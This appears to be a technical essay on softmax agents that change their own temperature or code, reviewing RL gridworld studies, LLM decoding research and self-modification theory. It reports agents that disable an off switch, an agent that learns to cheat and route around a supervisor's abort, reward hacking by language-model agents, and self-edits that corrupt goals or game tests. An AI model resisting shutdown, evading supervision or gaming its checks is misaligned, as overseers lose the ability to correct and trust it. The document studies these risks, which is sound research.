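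More entropy does not always improve accuracy, though. Jin and colleagues found a moderate positive rank correlation between entropy and accuracy on AIME 2024 (0.42), but a strong negative one on a coding test (−0.89). *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six training methods at two model sizes and found that ranking the methods by entropy did not rank them by accuracy. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training and still produced models that solved 61% and 71% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 77% for the best method at the larger size. Another method, designed to preserve entropy, did best on average at the smaller size, but at the larger size its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

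Yu and colleagues also found that the models were more random, token by token, in their failed attempts than in their successful ones, so some of the entropy that training removes is just error. But every trained model they could assess had also lost some variety in its correct solution methods, which an agent might want to keep for exploration. A single temperature can't remove the error and keep the variety, because it makes every choice more or less random at once.

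In all of these experiments, training changed how random the model was, and the researchers decided whether to resist the change. The model had no way to evaluate whether more or less entropy would be better for it.

### Language models that predict their own temperature

AutoDeco comes closer to an agent that sets its own temperature. In *The End of Manual Decoding*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) added two small networks to existing language models. Before each token, one network predicts a temperature from the model's internal state, and the other predicts a cutoff that excludes unlikely tokens. The researchers trained only these networks, for 400 steps, to make each next token in a set of sampled mathematics solutions as likely as possible.

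This training objective favours a temperature of zero only where the model's highest-scoring token is always correct. Suppose two tokens have scores of 1 and 0. If the higher-scoring one is correct 73% of the time, a temperature of 1 makes the correct tokens most likely. If it is correct 88% of the time, the best temperature is 0.5. The network therefore learns how far to rely on the highest-scoring token. Wang and colleagues found that easy tokens pulled the network's predictions too close to zero, so they left many of those tokens out of the training.

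The table gives average accuracy across four sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 | AutoDeco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 46.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.6% | 34.8% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 52.3% | 56.1% | 56.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.5% | 56.6% | 58.1% |

Three of the four models did clearly worse at temperature zero than at 1. This does not contradict the case for argmax, because a language model's scores measure how likely each token is to come next, not how likely it is to lead to a correct answer. An agent that sets its temperature to zero gets the full benefit only if the scores it maximizes measure what it cares about.

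The best fixed temperature also varied by task. For the Llama model it was 0.8 on one set of mathematics problems and 0.3 on a set of science questions. AutoDeco came within a point of the best fixed settings, which the researchers found by searching on the test questions.

The model computes its own temperature as it writes, but training determined how it does so. The same is true of Zhou and colleagues' system.

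Wang and colleagues also found that the model sometimes lowered its temperature when a user asked for more certain answers. After further training to respond to such requests, asking for low diversity reduced the average temperature from 0.72 to 0.61, with a decrease on 99 of 100 questions. But asking for no randomness at all lowered the temperature only modestly, and it stayed well above zero.

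## Whether the agent counts its own future randomness

At T = 1, an error-prone agent loses 0.27 of utility because it sometimes picks the worse option. It has a reason to lower its temperature only if its forecast of its own future includes that loss. Ke's agent expects its own mistakes and includes the loss in its forecast, but many learning programs leave it out.

An agent can value a future choice by the best option, by the average value of the options weighted by its probability of picking each, or by an estimate that it learned at its old temperature and assumes still holds. The table compares these three methods for a choice between options worth 1 and 0.

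| Temperature after the change | Best option | Average over real choices | Figure learned at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |

An agent that averages over its actual choices would give up as much as 0.15 of utility to lower its temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.5, and 0.27 to reach zero. An agent that looks only at the best option rates every temperature equally, so it would give up nothing. It would also raise its temperature from 1 to 100 in exchange for 0.01 of utility, although its actual expected utility at the later choice would fall from 0.73 to 0.50. The agent that relies on its old figure is equally indifferent to temperature, like the ignorant agent in the 2016 model of self-modification.

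Valuing a future choice by its best option is correct if the agent will use argmax when the choice comes, but mistaken if it will sample from a softmax.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Two standard methods in reinforcement learning differ on exactly this point. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. After each step, the agent has received a reward r and reached a new situation s′. It then moves its estimate a little way towards a target:

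Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. Q-learning takes the maximum over every action available in s′, while Sarsa uses a′, the action that the agent takes next. Sarsa is named after the state, action, reward, state and action that its update needs.

Suppose an agent first sets its temperature, for no reward, and then picks between options worth 1 and 0. Suppose also that there is no discounting and that the agent has already learned what each option gives. Q-learning's target for the first step is always 1, whichever temperature the agent sets and whichever option it then picks. Sarsa's target is 1 if the agent picks the better option and 0 if it picks the worse one, so the targets average 0.73 after the agent sets T = 1 and 0.88 after it sets T = 0.5. With many small updates, Sarsa's estimates settle around these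 averages, which are the real values of the two temperatures. Sarsa doesn't need the softmax formula to learn them, but it does need to try each temperature many times.

Q-learning ignores the agent's mistakes because designers usually reduce exploration as training goes on, and they want values that describe the best behaviour available rather than the behaviour of early training. Researchers call Q-learning off-policy because it learns about a policy other than the one the agent is following, and they call Sarsa on-policy.

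### Whisky and gold

Leike and colleagues built a small gridworld in which an agent can make itself more random. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a gold coin, which ends the episode, and loses 1 point for every step. A flask of whisky on the direct route is worth 5 points. Drinking it raises the agent's exploration rate, the chance that its next move is random, to 0.9.

With four possible moves, a random move sometimes matched the intended one, so the drunk agent made its intended move about 33% of the time. Before drinking, the exploration rate was 0.2, and the agent made its intended move 85% of the time. The agent could also observe whether it had drunk, so it could learn separate values for its drunk and sober states.

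The researchers tested two versions of Rainbow, one with its usual Q-learning update and one with the Sarsa update. The Q-learning version drank the whisky and earned less reward as a result, while the Sarsa version learned to walk around it. The researchers left out A2C, their other program, because it has no exploration rate for the whisky to raise.

Q-learning values the drunk state as if the agent will act optimally after drinking, which still means walking straight to the gold. The whisky is on the shortest route, so drinking it appears to add 5 points with no drawback.

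The result depended on how many steps of real rewards Rainbow adds up before it relies on an estimate of what comes after. The original design uses several steps, but Leike and colleagues cut this to one because with three the Q-learning version quickly learned to avoid the whisky. A three-step target includes some of the agent's random actions and assumes ideal behaviour only after those steps. A program can therefore count part of its future randomness, and in this gridworld that was enough for it to learn to avoid the whisky.

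### Which actions a learner counts

Leike and colleagues attributed the result to the difference between off-policy and on-policy learning. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed that this difference does not determine the result.

"How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified" studies problems in which the action carried out may differ from the one the agent's policy picks, for example because of a supervisor or a damaged motor. In its version of the whisky gridworld, drinking the whisky doesn't change the policy, but 90% of the actions the policy picks are replaced with random ones. Sarsa could therefore use either action as the "next action" in its update. Both versions are on-policy, but Virtual Sarsa updates on an action drawn from the agent's policy, while Empirical Sarsa updates on the action carried out.

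Langlois and Everitt shrank the grid from six cells by three to four by two, to make learning easier. They also biased the random moves away from the gold, because random moves do less harm on a small grid. Of these moves, 40% went left, 40% down, 10% right and 10% up. A drunk agent that tries to go right, towards the gold, therefore goes right 19% of the time and left 36% of the time. They trained each algorithm in 15 runs (ten, according to the paper's appendix).

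They also tested an evolution strategy, which has no action values. It tries variations on a whole policy and shifts towards the ones with higher total reward.

| Algorithm | What it learns from | Drinks the whisky? | Disables the off switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best next action | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Next action its policy picks | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Next action carried out | No | Yes |
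| Evolution strategy | Total reward | No | Yes |

More training would not have stopped Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa from drinking. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the values that would be right if nothing ever replaced its actions, as long as it keeps trying every action in every situation. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values if it meets that condition and its own exploration falls to zero over time.

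The last column comes from another of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds. The agent's route to its goal passes through a cell that has a 50% chance of freezing it until the episode ends. A button on a longer route disables the freezing. Both algorithms that avoided the whisky pressed the button, and the two that drank it did not. The foresight about losing control that would lead an agent to lower its temperature can also lead it to resist being switched off by a supervisor.

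Designers can separate the two by choosing what the agent records. If it records the action it chose, even when a different one was carried out, the whisky's effect becomes part of the environment. Q-learning then learns that choosing "right" while drunk often doesn't move the agent right, and it avoids the whisky. Similarly, in the two-option example, if a faulty motor carries out the agent's choice of the better option only 73% of the time, Q-learning will learn that choosing this option is worth 0.73 and will value the later choice at 0.73 too. Q-learning can therefore account for randomness in how a choice is carried out, but not for randomness in the choice itself.

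Empirical Sarsa also falls short, because it allows for interference with later actions but values the present action as if nothing will interfere with it. In one test, an agent had three levers worth 1, 0 and −1, and a device favoured whichever levers the agent's policy made less likely. Empirical Sarsa always aimed for the lever worth 1 and averaged −0.46, as did Q-learning. The evolution strategy learned to aim mostly for the lever worth −1 and averaged 0.55.

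Empirical Sarsa may also plan around its own bad behaviour instead of correcting it. In another test, the agent could do a task for real or in a simulation, and cheating scored one point more than honest work in either place. If the agent's policy cheated in the simulation, a supervisor aborted the real task and the agent scored −3. Empirical Sarsa learned to cheat in both places, expected the supervisor to abort the real task, and so chose the simulation. It scored 1 there, when honest work on the real task would have scored 2. An agent like this would lower its temperature only if it could do so as a separate action, before reaching the choices that its randomness would spoil.

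### Language models and the whisky

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) gave the gridworld to two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The instructions described the whisky as an "item" worth 5 and didn't mention that it would randomize 90% of later actions. Each model listed all its moves before starting, so it couldn't recover from a random one.

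Without a chance to learn from earlier attempts, both models walked through the whisky and scored 1. In another condition, each model made three attempts, read back its moves and rewards, and rewrote its own instructions. After one round of this, both models took the six-step route around the whisky and scored 44, even when the reward was their only feedback.

Gallego also tested a version about writing software, in which a plugin gave 5 points and then corrupted later actions with 90% probability. The models scored −3 without reflection and 43 with it.

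These models could not foresee the randomness the first time, and they didn't need to understand it afterwards, because they could learn from total reward that one route was worse, as the evolution strategy did. In a condition that warned the model whenever it did something dangerous, Claude wrote rules that treat the whisky cell as a wall and don't mention loss of control. Such a rule keeps the agent away from this whisky cell but gives it no reason to prefer less randomness in general.

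Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, told their models even less. The prompt showed the grid as text, the model's own symbol and the four possible moves, but left out the rewards and the effect of the whisky. The models chose one move at a time and could see their last four steps. These are the average scores over 100 episodes.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
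| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 45.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 47.9 |

Çağatan and Zhao describe the task as nearly solved, but the highest scores require drinking the whisky. The route around it earns at most 44, while walking straight through takes four steps and earns 51 if every move goes as intended. GPT-5-mini averaged 47.9, so it must have drunk the whisky in at least 55% of its episodes.

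Drinking also seems to have done the model little harm. A drunk agent scores above 44 only if it reaches the gold within ten moves, which would rarely happen if nine in ten of its moves were random. Most likely, the whisky never randomized the models' moves in this version. In that case, drinking was the right choice, and the scores are not evidence of how a language model would treat a change to its own randomness.

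### Refusing more randomness and seeking less

The whisky could raise an agent's exploration rate, but no agent could lower its rate below the starting value. The experiments therefore show whether an agent refuses extra randomness, but not whether it would work to remove the randomness it has.

The values that lead an agent to refuse more randomness should also lead it to reduce the randomness it already has. The Sarsa version of Rainbow turned down 5 points and a shorter route to keep its exploration rate at 0.2. An agent that started at 0.9 but had the same values should therefore give up 5 points to get down to 0.2, while one using Q-learning would give up nothing. But an agent that started at 0.9 would have to learn those values while moving almost at random, and neither Leike and colleagues nor Langlois and Everitt tested whether it could.

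The whisky's noise also differs from softmax noise because it does not depend on how bad a mistake would be. At an exploration rate of 0.9, an agent choosing between two options takes the better one 55% of the time, whether the gap between them is 1 or 100. A softmax agent at T = 5 also takes the better option 55% of the time when the gap is 1, but almost always takes it when the gap is 100.

In this gridworld the difference may not matter much. On open floor, each of the three wrong moves leaves the agent two points worse off than the right one. At T = 5, a softmax agent would make the right move 33% of the time, about as often as the drunk agent does. A whisky that raised the temperature to 5 should therefore be nearly as harmful, and a Sarsa learner should refuse it too. On a grid with a cliff, the softmax agent would still make wrong moves on open floor but would rarely step off the edge,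 so the whisky's 5 points might be worth the extra randomness.

### Values learned at another temperature

An agent that averages over its own choices can still misjudge a change in its temperature, because it learned that average at a single temperature. At T = 1, it learns that a menu with options worth 1 and 0 is worth 0.73. If its temperature then rises to 2, the menu is worth 0.62, but the agent will be overconfident and rate it above a guaranteed 0.7. If its temperature instead falls to 0.5, the menu is worth 0.88, but the agent will be too cautious and rate it below a guaranteed 0.8.

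These errors can grow over a long plan. Suppose a plan works only if ten choices all go right, each with the same odds as in the two-option example. It succeeds 4.4% of the time at T = 1 and 0.9% of the time at T = 2, so an agent acting at T = 2 with values learned at T = 1 would overestimate the plan's chances fivefold.

One remedy is to include the temperature in the agent's state, as Leike and colleagues did when they let the agent observe whether it had drunk. Sarsa can then learn a separate value for each temperature, but it has to act at the bad ones to do so. An agent that knows the utilities of its options can avoid those trials by calculating its choice probabilities from the softmax formula. This takes one line of arithmetic per temperature for a single choice, but for a sequence the agent has to work backwards from the last choice. A new temperature changes the value of every later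 menu, and therefore the odds of every earlier choice.

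## When the decision to change temperature is itself random

If an agent's randomness is error, it gets the most from its later choices at a temperature of zero. But a softmax agent chooses its temperature with the same randomness as everything else, so it may pick a worse one.

Suppose an agent at T = 1 can either keep that temperature or set it to zero, and will then face n decisions between options worth 1 and 0. If it foresees its own errors, it values each decision at 0.73 if it keeps its temperature and at 1 if it switches to zero. The total difference is 0.27n, so the odds of picking zero are exp(0.27n). The agent picks zero 57% of the time with one later decision and 94% of the time with ten.

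The same calculation gives different results for agents that start at other temperatures.

| Present temperature | Chance of picking zero, n = 1 | Chance of picking zero, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 62% |
| 2 | 55% | 87% |
| 1 | 57% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% |

The agent's tendency to choose zero temperature is strongest near T = 0.78. At T = 10, it loses almost half a unit at every decision, but it chooses too randomly to do much about it. At T = 0.1, it errs so rarely that zero looks hardly any better than its current temperature, so it has almost no tendency to remove the randomness that remains.

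Some language models already choose from a list of temperatures in this way. In *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) added a small network to a Llama model with eight billion parameters. The network uses a softmax over learned scores to give each temperature on a fixed list a probability. During training, the system drew temperatures at random from these probabilities, and the network learned to favour those that had led to better responses. It learned to pick low temperatures for mathematics and higher ones for creative writing. Once trained, the model always uses the most probable temperature, although it still draws its words at random.

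An error-prone agent would also benefit from using argmax to decide whether to change its temperature and softmax for every other decision. It would then set its temperature to zero even if only one later decision were at stake.

### Counting the options

An agent that can edit itself has far more than two options. Suppose the agent at T = 1 can also make 1,000 modifications that don't affect its behavior, such as renaming a variable in its code. Each is worth exactly as much as keeping the present temperature, so the agent has 1,001 ways to stay the same and one way to reach temperature zero. It picks zero 0.13% of the time for n = 1 and 1.4% for n = 10. The probability of picking zero exceeds 50% only when n is at least 26.

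The agent still values a temperature of zero as highly as before. Softmax gives each option its own share of probability, so a bad outcome becomes likely if many options lead to it. The language model in Pitis's example has the same problem when it chooses among ten paraphrases of one answer and one distinct reply. It usually gives the paraphrased answer only because that answer has more wordings.

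If the stakes are high enough, the agent can still be likely to pick zero from a long list, because the number of decisions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options. With a million useless modifications, the agent is more likely than not to pick zero once n reaches 52. But an agent that discounts the future may never face stakes that high. If each decision counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, an endless series of decisions is worth as much as ten undiscounted ones, and the agent picks zero from the list of 1,002 options 1.4% of the time. To pick it more often than not, the agent would need a discount factor above about 0.96.

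*Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and Fast, 2012) reports that over 30% of random changes to the code of 22 programs made no difference to the programs' test results. Most of the other changes presumably did some damage, which matters even more for an agent that edits itself. Suppose such an agent has a million possible edits. One sets its temperature to zero, 300,000 change nothing, and the rest make it take the worse option every time. With one later decision at stake, an agent at T = 1 damages itself 53% of the time. With ten, it does so only 0.2% of the time, but it picks zero less than once in 20,000 tries. It becomes more likely than not to pick zero only when at least 47 decisions are at stake.

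The nested logit model that Pitis recommends for paraphrases would help here too. The agent would treat all edits that change nothing as one group, choose between groups at T = 1, and use a lower temperature within each group. At a temperature of 0.1 within the group, the 1,001 ways to stay the same count as only about two options, and the agent picks zero 88% of the time for n = 10. But to form the groups, the agent must know which edits leave its behaviour unchanged, and an edited program can pass every test and still behave differently in an untested case.

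People seem to do some grouping of this kind. *LESS is More* (2020), a study of how to model human choices, reports an online experiment in which people chose between two different paths, and then some of them saw extra paths that resembled the one on the right. Softmax predicts that the extra paths will draw people away from the path on the left. A rule that allows for similarity between options predicts a smaller change, and it matched people's choices more closely.

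### Repeated offers

An agent that fails to lower its temperature may get another chance. Suppose it repeatedly chooses a temperature of 2, 1, 0.5 or 0 and then makes one decision between options worth 1 and 0. When choosing a temperature, it looks ahead only to the next decision. The softmax formula gives these chances of moving from each temperature to each of the others.

| Present temperature | To 2 | To 1 | To 0.5 | To 0 |
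|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 24% | 26% | 27% |
| 1 | 21% | 23% | 27% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

This is a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. The bottom row differs from the others because an agent at temperature zero chooses by argmax. Zero is the best temperature on the list, so the agent picks it again every time. A state that a process can never leave is called absorbing. LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains*, a textbook chapter, proves that a finite chain will reach an absorbing state with probability 1 if it can get to one from every state.

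In this example, the agent has at least a 27% chance of moving to zero at every offer, whatever its current temperature. The chance that it is still above zero after k offers is therefore at most 0.73^k, which is about 4% after ten offers and approaches zero as the offers continue. Starting from T = 1, the agent needs 3.2 offers on average to reach zero. It may become more random on the way, since it moves from T = 1 to T = 2 about a fifth of the time.

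Useless modifications delay this result without changing it. If the agent at T = 1 can only keep its temperature, set it to zero, or make one of 1,000 useless changes, it takes 766 offers on average to reach zero.

It gets there much faster if it looks further ahead. Failing to pick zero now means making errors until it does pick zero, so an agent that expects to take a long time has more to gain from acting at once. Write p for the chance that it picks zero at each offer. Without discounting, the gain from picking zero now is 0.27/p, since 1/p is the average number of offers it would otherwise need. Putting that gain into the softmax formula gives

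p = exp(0.27/p) / (exp(0.27/p) + 1001)

which has one solution, p = 6.4%. The agent then needs about 16 offers on average. Its low chance of choosing well later is what makes it choose better now, but only if it foresees that it will choose its future temperatures at random too.

### What can keep the agent from zero

The offers may stop while the agent is still at T = 1. With 1,000 useless modifications on the list, the short-sighted agent has a 98.7% chance of being there after ten offers. An update can also prevent later improvements. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools. It constructs a case in which a successful first update leaves the agent with no chance of producing another that qualifies.

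Even with endless offers, the agent may never reach zero temperature if the list of useless modifications grows too quickly. If the list doubles with each offer, the short-sighted agent's chances of picking zero start at 0.13% and roughly halve each time. These chances add up to less than 0.3%, so the agent will almost certainly never reach zero. Simulated annealing can get stuck for the same reason if it cools too fast.

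Ties between temperatures can make the agent leave temperature zero. An agent that values each later choice by its best option, as Q-learning does, rates every temperature equally. If it breaks ties at random, it will spend a quarter of its time at each of the four temperatures. An agent that forecasts its choices correctly has ties only when its temperature makes no difference to what it expects, for example when it has no decisions left. It might then leave zero too, but would expect to lose nothing.

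Zero may also be missing from the list. If the agent can choose only among 2, 1 and 0.5, it keeps moving between them. In the long run it is at 0.5 after 39% of offers if it faces one decision between offers, and after 93% if it faces ten and takes them all into account. Zhou and colleagues' system has a similar limit, because its network draws temperatures from between a fixed minimum and maximum. Adding zero to a continuous range would not help a softmax agent either, because it would spread its probability over infinitely many temperatures and have no chance of picking exactly zero.

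*Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) describes a method for training language models that keeps a probability for each of several candidate temperatures. It updates these probabilities according to how well each candidate would have done on answers the model has already produced. The method uses min-max scaling, which gives the lowest-scoring candidate a probability of zero and so removes it as an option. Softmax always leaves some chance of picking every temperature, and the argument that the agent would reach a temperature of zero depends on that.

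The most serious problem is that the agent may irreversibly change its goals before its temperature reaches zero. If one available edit makes the agent permanently prefer the worse option, then both that preference and zero temperature are absorbing states. LibreTexts illustrates this with a man who wanders at random between his home and a bar and stays at whichever he reaches first. If he starts one block from home and three from the bar, he ends up at home three times out of four.

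The odds that the agent ends at zero temperature with its goals intact are exp(n) to 1, where n is the number of decisions it takes into account at each offer. With n = 1, it ends up with the wrong goals 27% of the time. With n = 10, that chance is about one in 22,000, but 1,000 harmful edits of the same kind would raise it to 4.3%. Useless modifications don't change these odds because they delay both outcomes equally.

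Even an edit the agent could undo may become permanent. An agent with altered goals would still want to make fewer errors in pursuing them, so it would tend to set its temperature to zero. After that, it would never change its goals back by accident.

### Losses that grow over time

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak's 2020 analysis is more pessimistic than the Markov chain model. It covers ε-optimizers, agents whose choices may fall short of the best by up to ε, and assumes a discount factor of γ and a utility between 0 and 1 at each step.

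Tětek and colleagues prove that by step t, self-modification can cost such an agent up to

ε/γ^(t−1), or 1/(1−γ) if that is smaller

The proof relies on discounting. A loss of δ from step t onwards counts as only γ^(t−1)δ at step 1, and the agent's first choice keeps this discounted loss to ε or less. The cap applies because an agent that earns at most 1 per step can lose at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). If ε is zero, the possible loss is also zero, which agrees with Everitt and colleagues' theorem for perfectly rational agents.

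With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the most the agent could lose in total is 10, and the bound on its loss reaches that cap at about step 67. The next table compares this bound with those that Tětek and colleagues prove for two agents that always choose perfectly but have slightly wrong information. One has a utility function that is off by up to 0.01 at each step, and the other has beliefs about its next observation that are off by up to one percentage point.

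| Step | Imperfect choices | Wrong goals | Wrong beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.65 |
| 21 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 1.65 |
| 41 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 1.65 |
| 61 | 5.56 | 0.20 | 1.65 |
| 67 | 10 | 0.20 | 1.65 |

The agent that chooses imperfectly starts with by far the lowest limit on its loss, but that limit rises above the limit for the agent with wrong goals at step 30 and above the limit for the agent with wrong beliefs at step 50. The other two limits stay constant because those agents never pick a successor that looks worse to them.

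Tětek and colleagues also construct an agent that shows how the worst case can happen. It has two actions, worth 1 and 0, and follows a list of policies, each of which installs the next. With these numbers, it takes the action worth 1 for 66 steps and then takes the action worth 0 forever. The agent counts as an ε-optimizer because everything after step 66 is worth less than 0.01 when valued at step 1. When valued at step 67, however, it has lost all the utility it could still have earned.

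An ε-optimizer that cannot modify itself must choose within ε of the best at every step, so it could not behave like this. With self-modification, the guarantee covers the first agent's choice but not its successors'.

The limit also holds only on average over what the agent might observe. If some event has a 0.1% chance of happening at the first step, the agent can choose a successor that loses 9 utility if it does, since that lowers expected utility by only 0.009.

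How much this matters depends on why the agent discounts. If it really cares that little about step 67, it has lost almost nothing by its own standard. But if its designers care about the long run and added discounting only to make planning easier, the loss matters to them. In slides from a 2021 workshop, Tětek and colleagues call exponential discounting "the culprit" and ask what could replace it. More patience slows the limit's growth. With γ = 0.99, the limit reaches its cap, which is now 100, only at about step 918.

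### Softmax and the worst case

These results describe the worst case for ε-optimizers. A softmax agent is not an ε-optimizer, because it can pick any available option and no fixed ε limits its mistakes. Only its average loss is limited, to at most T ln n for one choice among n options. The proof also works for averages, so a limit of L on the average loss, valued at step 1, still allows an average loss of up to L/γ^(t−1) at step t.

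Large mistakes are rare under softmax, but discounting can make a large loss in the distant future count as a small mistake. Suppose the agent at T = 1, with γ = 0.9, could install a successor that would behave exactly as it does for 66 steps and then always take the worse option. This would lower the agent's discounted utility by only 0.007, so given a choice between the successor and its present policy, it would pick the successor 49.8% of the time.

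The agent would gain 2.69 by setting its temperature to zero, so it would usually do that if it could. If offers repeat and the agent can't undo either change, it ends up with the delayed failure about 6% of the time. But if the list holds 1,000 different delayed failures and still only one way to reach zero, it ends up with one of them 98.5% of the time.

We don't know whether real agents would face lists like that. Tětek and colleagues leave random models of limited rationality to future work, though they suspect that many realistic models would show similar growth in the long run. They also ask whether an agent that knew about its own limitations would be more reluctant to modify itself. Knowing about its errors helps the forward-looking agent at T = 1 reach zero sooner. It helps much less with delayed failures, because the agent already foresees them but gives them too little weight.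 Tětek and colleagues also don't model any way for people to correct the agent once it has gone wrong.

One remedy is to let the agent propose changes at random but adopt them only if they pass a test. In Cai and colleagues' version, the agent tries each change on a sample of tasks and adopts it only if the measured gain on tasks it had been failing outweighs measurement error and any likely loss on tasks it had been getting right. Cai and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance of adopting a change that brings no real improvement.

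These chances add up over a series of updates. If each update has a limit of 1%, a hundred updates have a combined limit of 100%, which guarantees nothing. But if the limit starts at 2.5% and halves with every update, the total never exceeds 5%. The tests must therefore become stricter with each update. A softmax agent that stays at T = 1 and faces the same list each time gets no more careful, so its total risk keeps rising until the agent reaches T = 0 or makes a change it cannot undo.

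Testing also depends on measuring the right thing. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers programs that must solve a set of tasks, and a test that counts only the tasks finished within a time limit. It constructs a series of updates that each pass the test by raising the score. Over the series, the score rises from 0 to k, but the number of tasks the program would solve with unlimited time falls from 2k to k.

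This does not contradict the constant limit for agents with slightly wrong goals, because the test score here starts far from the truth. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the decline. It is still an open question how fast the decline could grow if the program proposing the updates adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

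## How to tell which kind of softmax agent one has

An agent that picks the better of two options 73% of the time may be making errors, following shifting tastes, valuing its own randomness or saving on thought. If someone offered it a maximizer's choice rule, supplied any extra thinking the rule needed and asked for nothing in return, it should accept if it makes errors or saves on thought, and otherwise refuse. But we can't tell which kind of agent it is by counting how often it picks the better option, even if we widen the gap between the options, because the odds of picking the better one are exp(gap/T) for all four kinds.

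### Whether extra options are welcome

Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, describe agents that all follow the softmax rule at T = 1 but differ in how they value a menu they will face later. A menu of n items is worth

V = ln Σ exp(uᵢ) − κ ln n

where κ is the agent's choice aversion. At κ = 0 the agent welcomes every extra item, like an agent with shifting tastes or an entropy bonus. At κ = 1 the formula gives the menu value of an agent with an information cost and an even default, which is lower by T ln n. An agent with κ between 0 and 1 has both motives, since it maximizes expected utility plus (1 − κ) times entropy, minus κ times the KL divergence from an even split.

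Fudenberg and Strzalecki suggest that κ = 1 could also describe an agent that worries about choosing bad items by accident. But no single κ reproduces the values of Ke's error-prone agent, which values a menu at the expected value of the item it will choose. Matching that agent requires κ = 0.84 for a menu of two items worth 1 and 0, and κ = 1 for a menu of two equally good items. The table applies the formulas to four menus.

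| Agent | 1 alone | 1 and 0 | 1 and another 1 | 1, 0 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting tastes or entropy bonus (κ = 0) | 1 | 1.31 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Information cost (κ = 1) | 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Error | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.72 |

Given a menu of two items worth 1 and 0, both the error-prone agent and the agent with an information cost would remove the item worth 0. We can distinguish them by offering to add an item worth 0.7 to this menu. The agent with an information cost would accept, because it welcomes any item worth more than 0.62, while the error-prone agent would decline, because it already expects 0.73 from the original menu.

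We can also estimate κ without knowing the utilities. Fudenberg and Strzalecki prove that an agent welcomes a second item on a one-item menu only if it would pick that item with probability above 1 − 2^(−κ). This threshold is zero at κ = 0 and one half at κ = 1. An agent that would pick the new item 27% of the time welcomes it when κ is below 0.45.

One of their examples is a magazine subscription. A reader can decide each week whether to buy an issue, or decide once by subscribing. Leaving price aside, a reader who would skip 27% of issues is more likely than not to subscribe if κ is above 0.45. The threshold is the same as before because subscribing removes skipping, the less attractive option, from every later menu.

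Whether an agent prefers to choose now or later is another clue. Suppose an agent will receive one of two items next year, worth 1 and 0, and anything a year away counts 10% less. It can choose the item now or next year. At κ = 0, choosing now is worth 1.24 and waiting 1.18, because the agent likes choosing and wants to do it sooner. At κ = 1, choosing now is worth 0.55 and waiting 0.56, because the agent dislikes choosing and would rather postpone it.

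Real people can have other reasons to decide early or late, such as getting a decision over with or waiting for more information. Fudenberg and Strzalecki knew of no data on how many people prefer both larger menus and earlier decisions, or have any other combination of preferences about menu size and timing. Menu values also can't distinguish an agent with shifting tastes from one with an entropy bonus, since both have κ = 0.

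### Asking the same question again

Someone whose tastes shift with their mood or the weather should give the same answer when a question is repeated a few seconds later, but someone who likes to randomize may not. Agranov and Ortoleva used this difference to test 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles (*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, 2015).

The students chose between pairs of lotteries. In one part of the session, each of ten questions came up several times with other questions in between, and nobody told the students about the repeats. In a later part, seven of the questions came up three times in a row, and the students knew this in advance. The researchers paid each student for one randomly selected round from these two parts, so nobody could build a portfolio of lotteries by varying their answers.

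When the repeats were far apart, 90% of the students gave different answers to at least one question, compared with 71% when the repeats came in a row. The pattern that deliberate randomization predicts fitted 61% of students, who varied their answers in both cases but never on questions where one lottery was better in every respect. Another 23% varied only when the repeats were far apart, as shifting tastes or noisy estimates would predict, and 6% never varied.

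The students don't seem to have thought the questions through again each time. On hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better, they took a median of seven seconds over the first of three consecutive repeats and two seconds over each of the others, which is about as long as it takes to move the mouse. Afterwards, 79% of those who had varied their answers across consecutive repeats said they had done so on purpose, and none said it was by mistake. Most of this 79% mentioned hedging, diversification or how risky the lotteries were.

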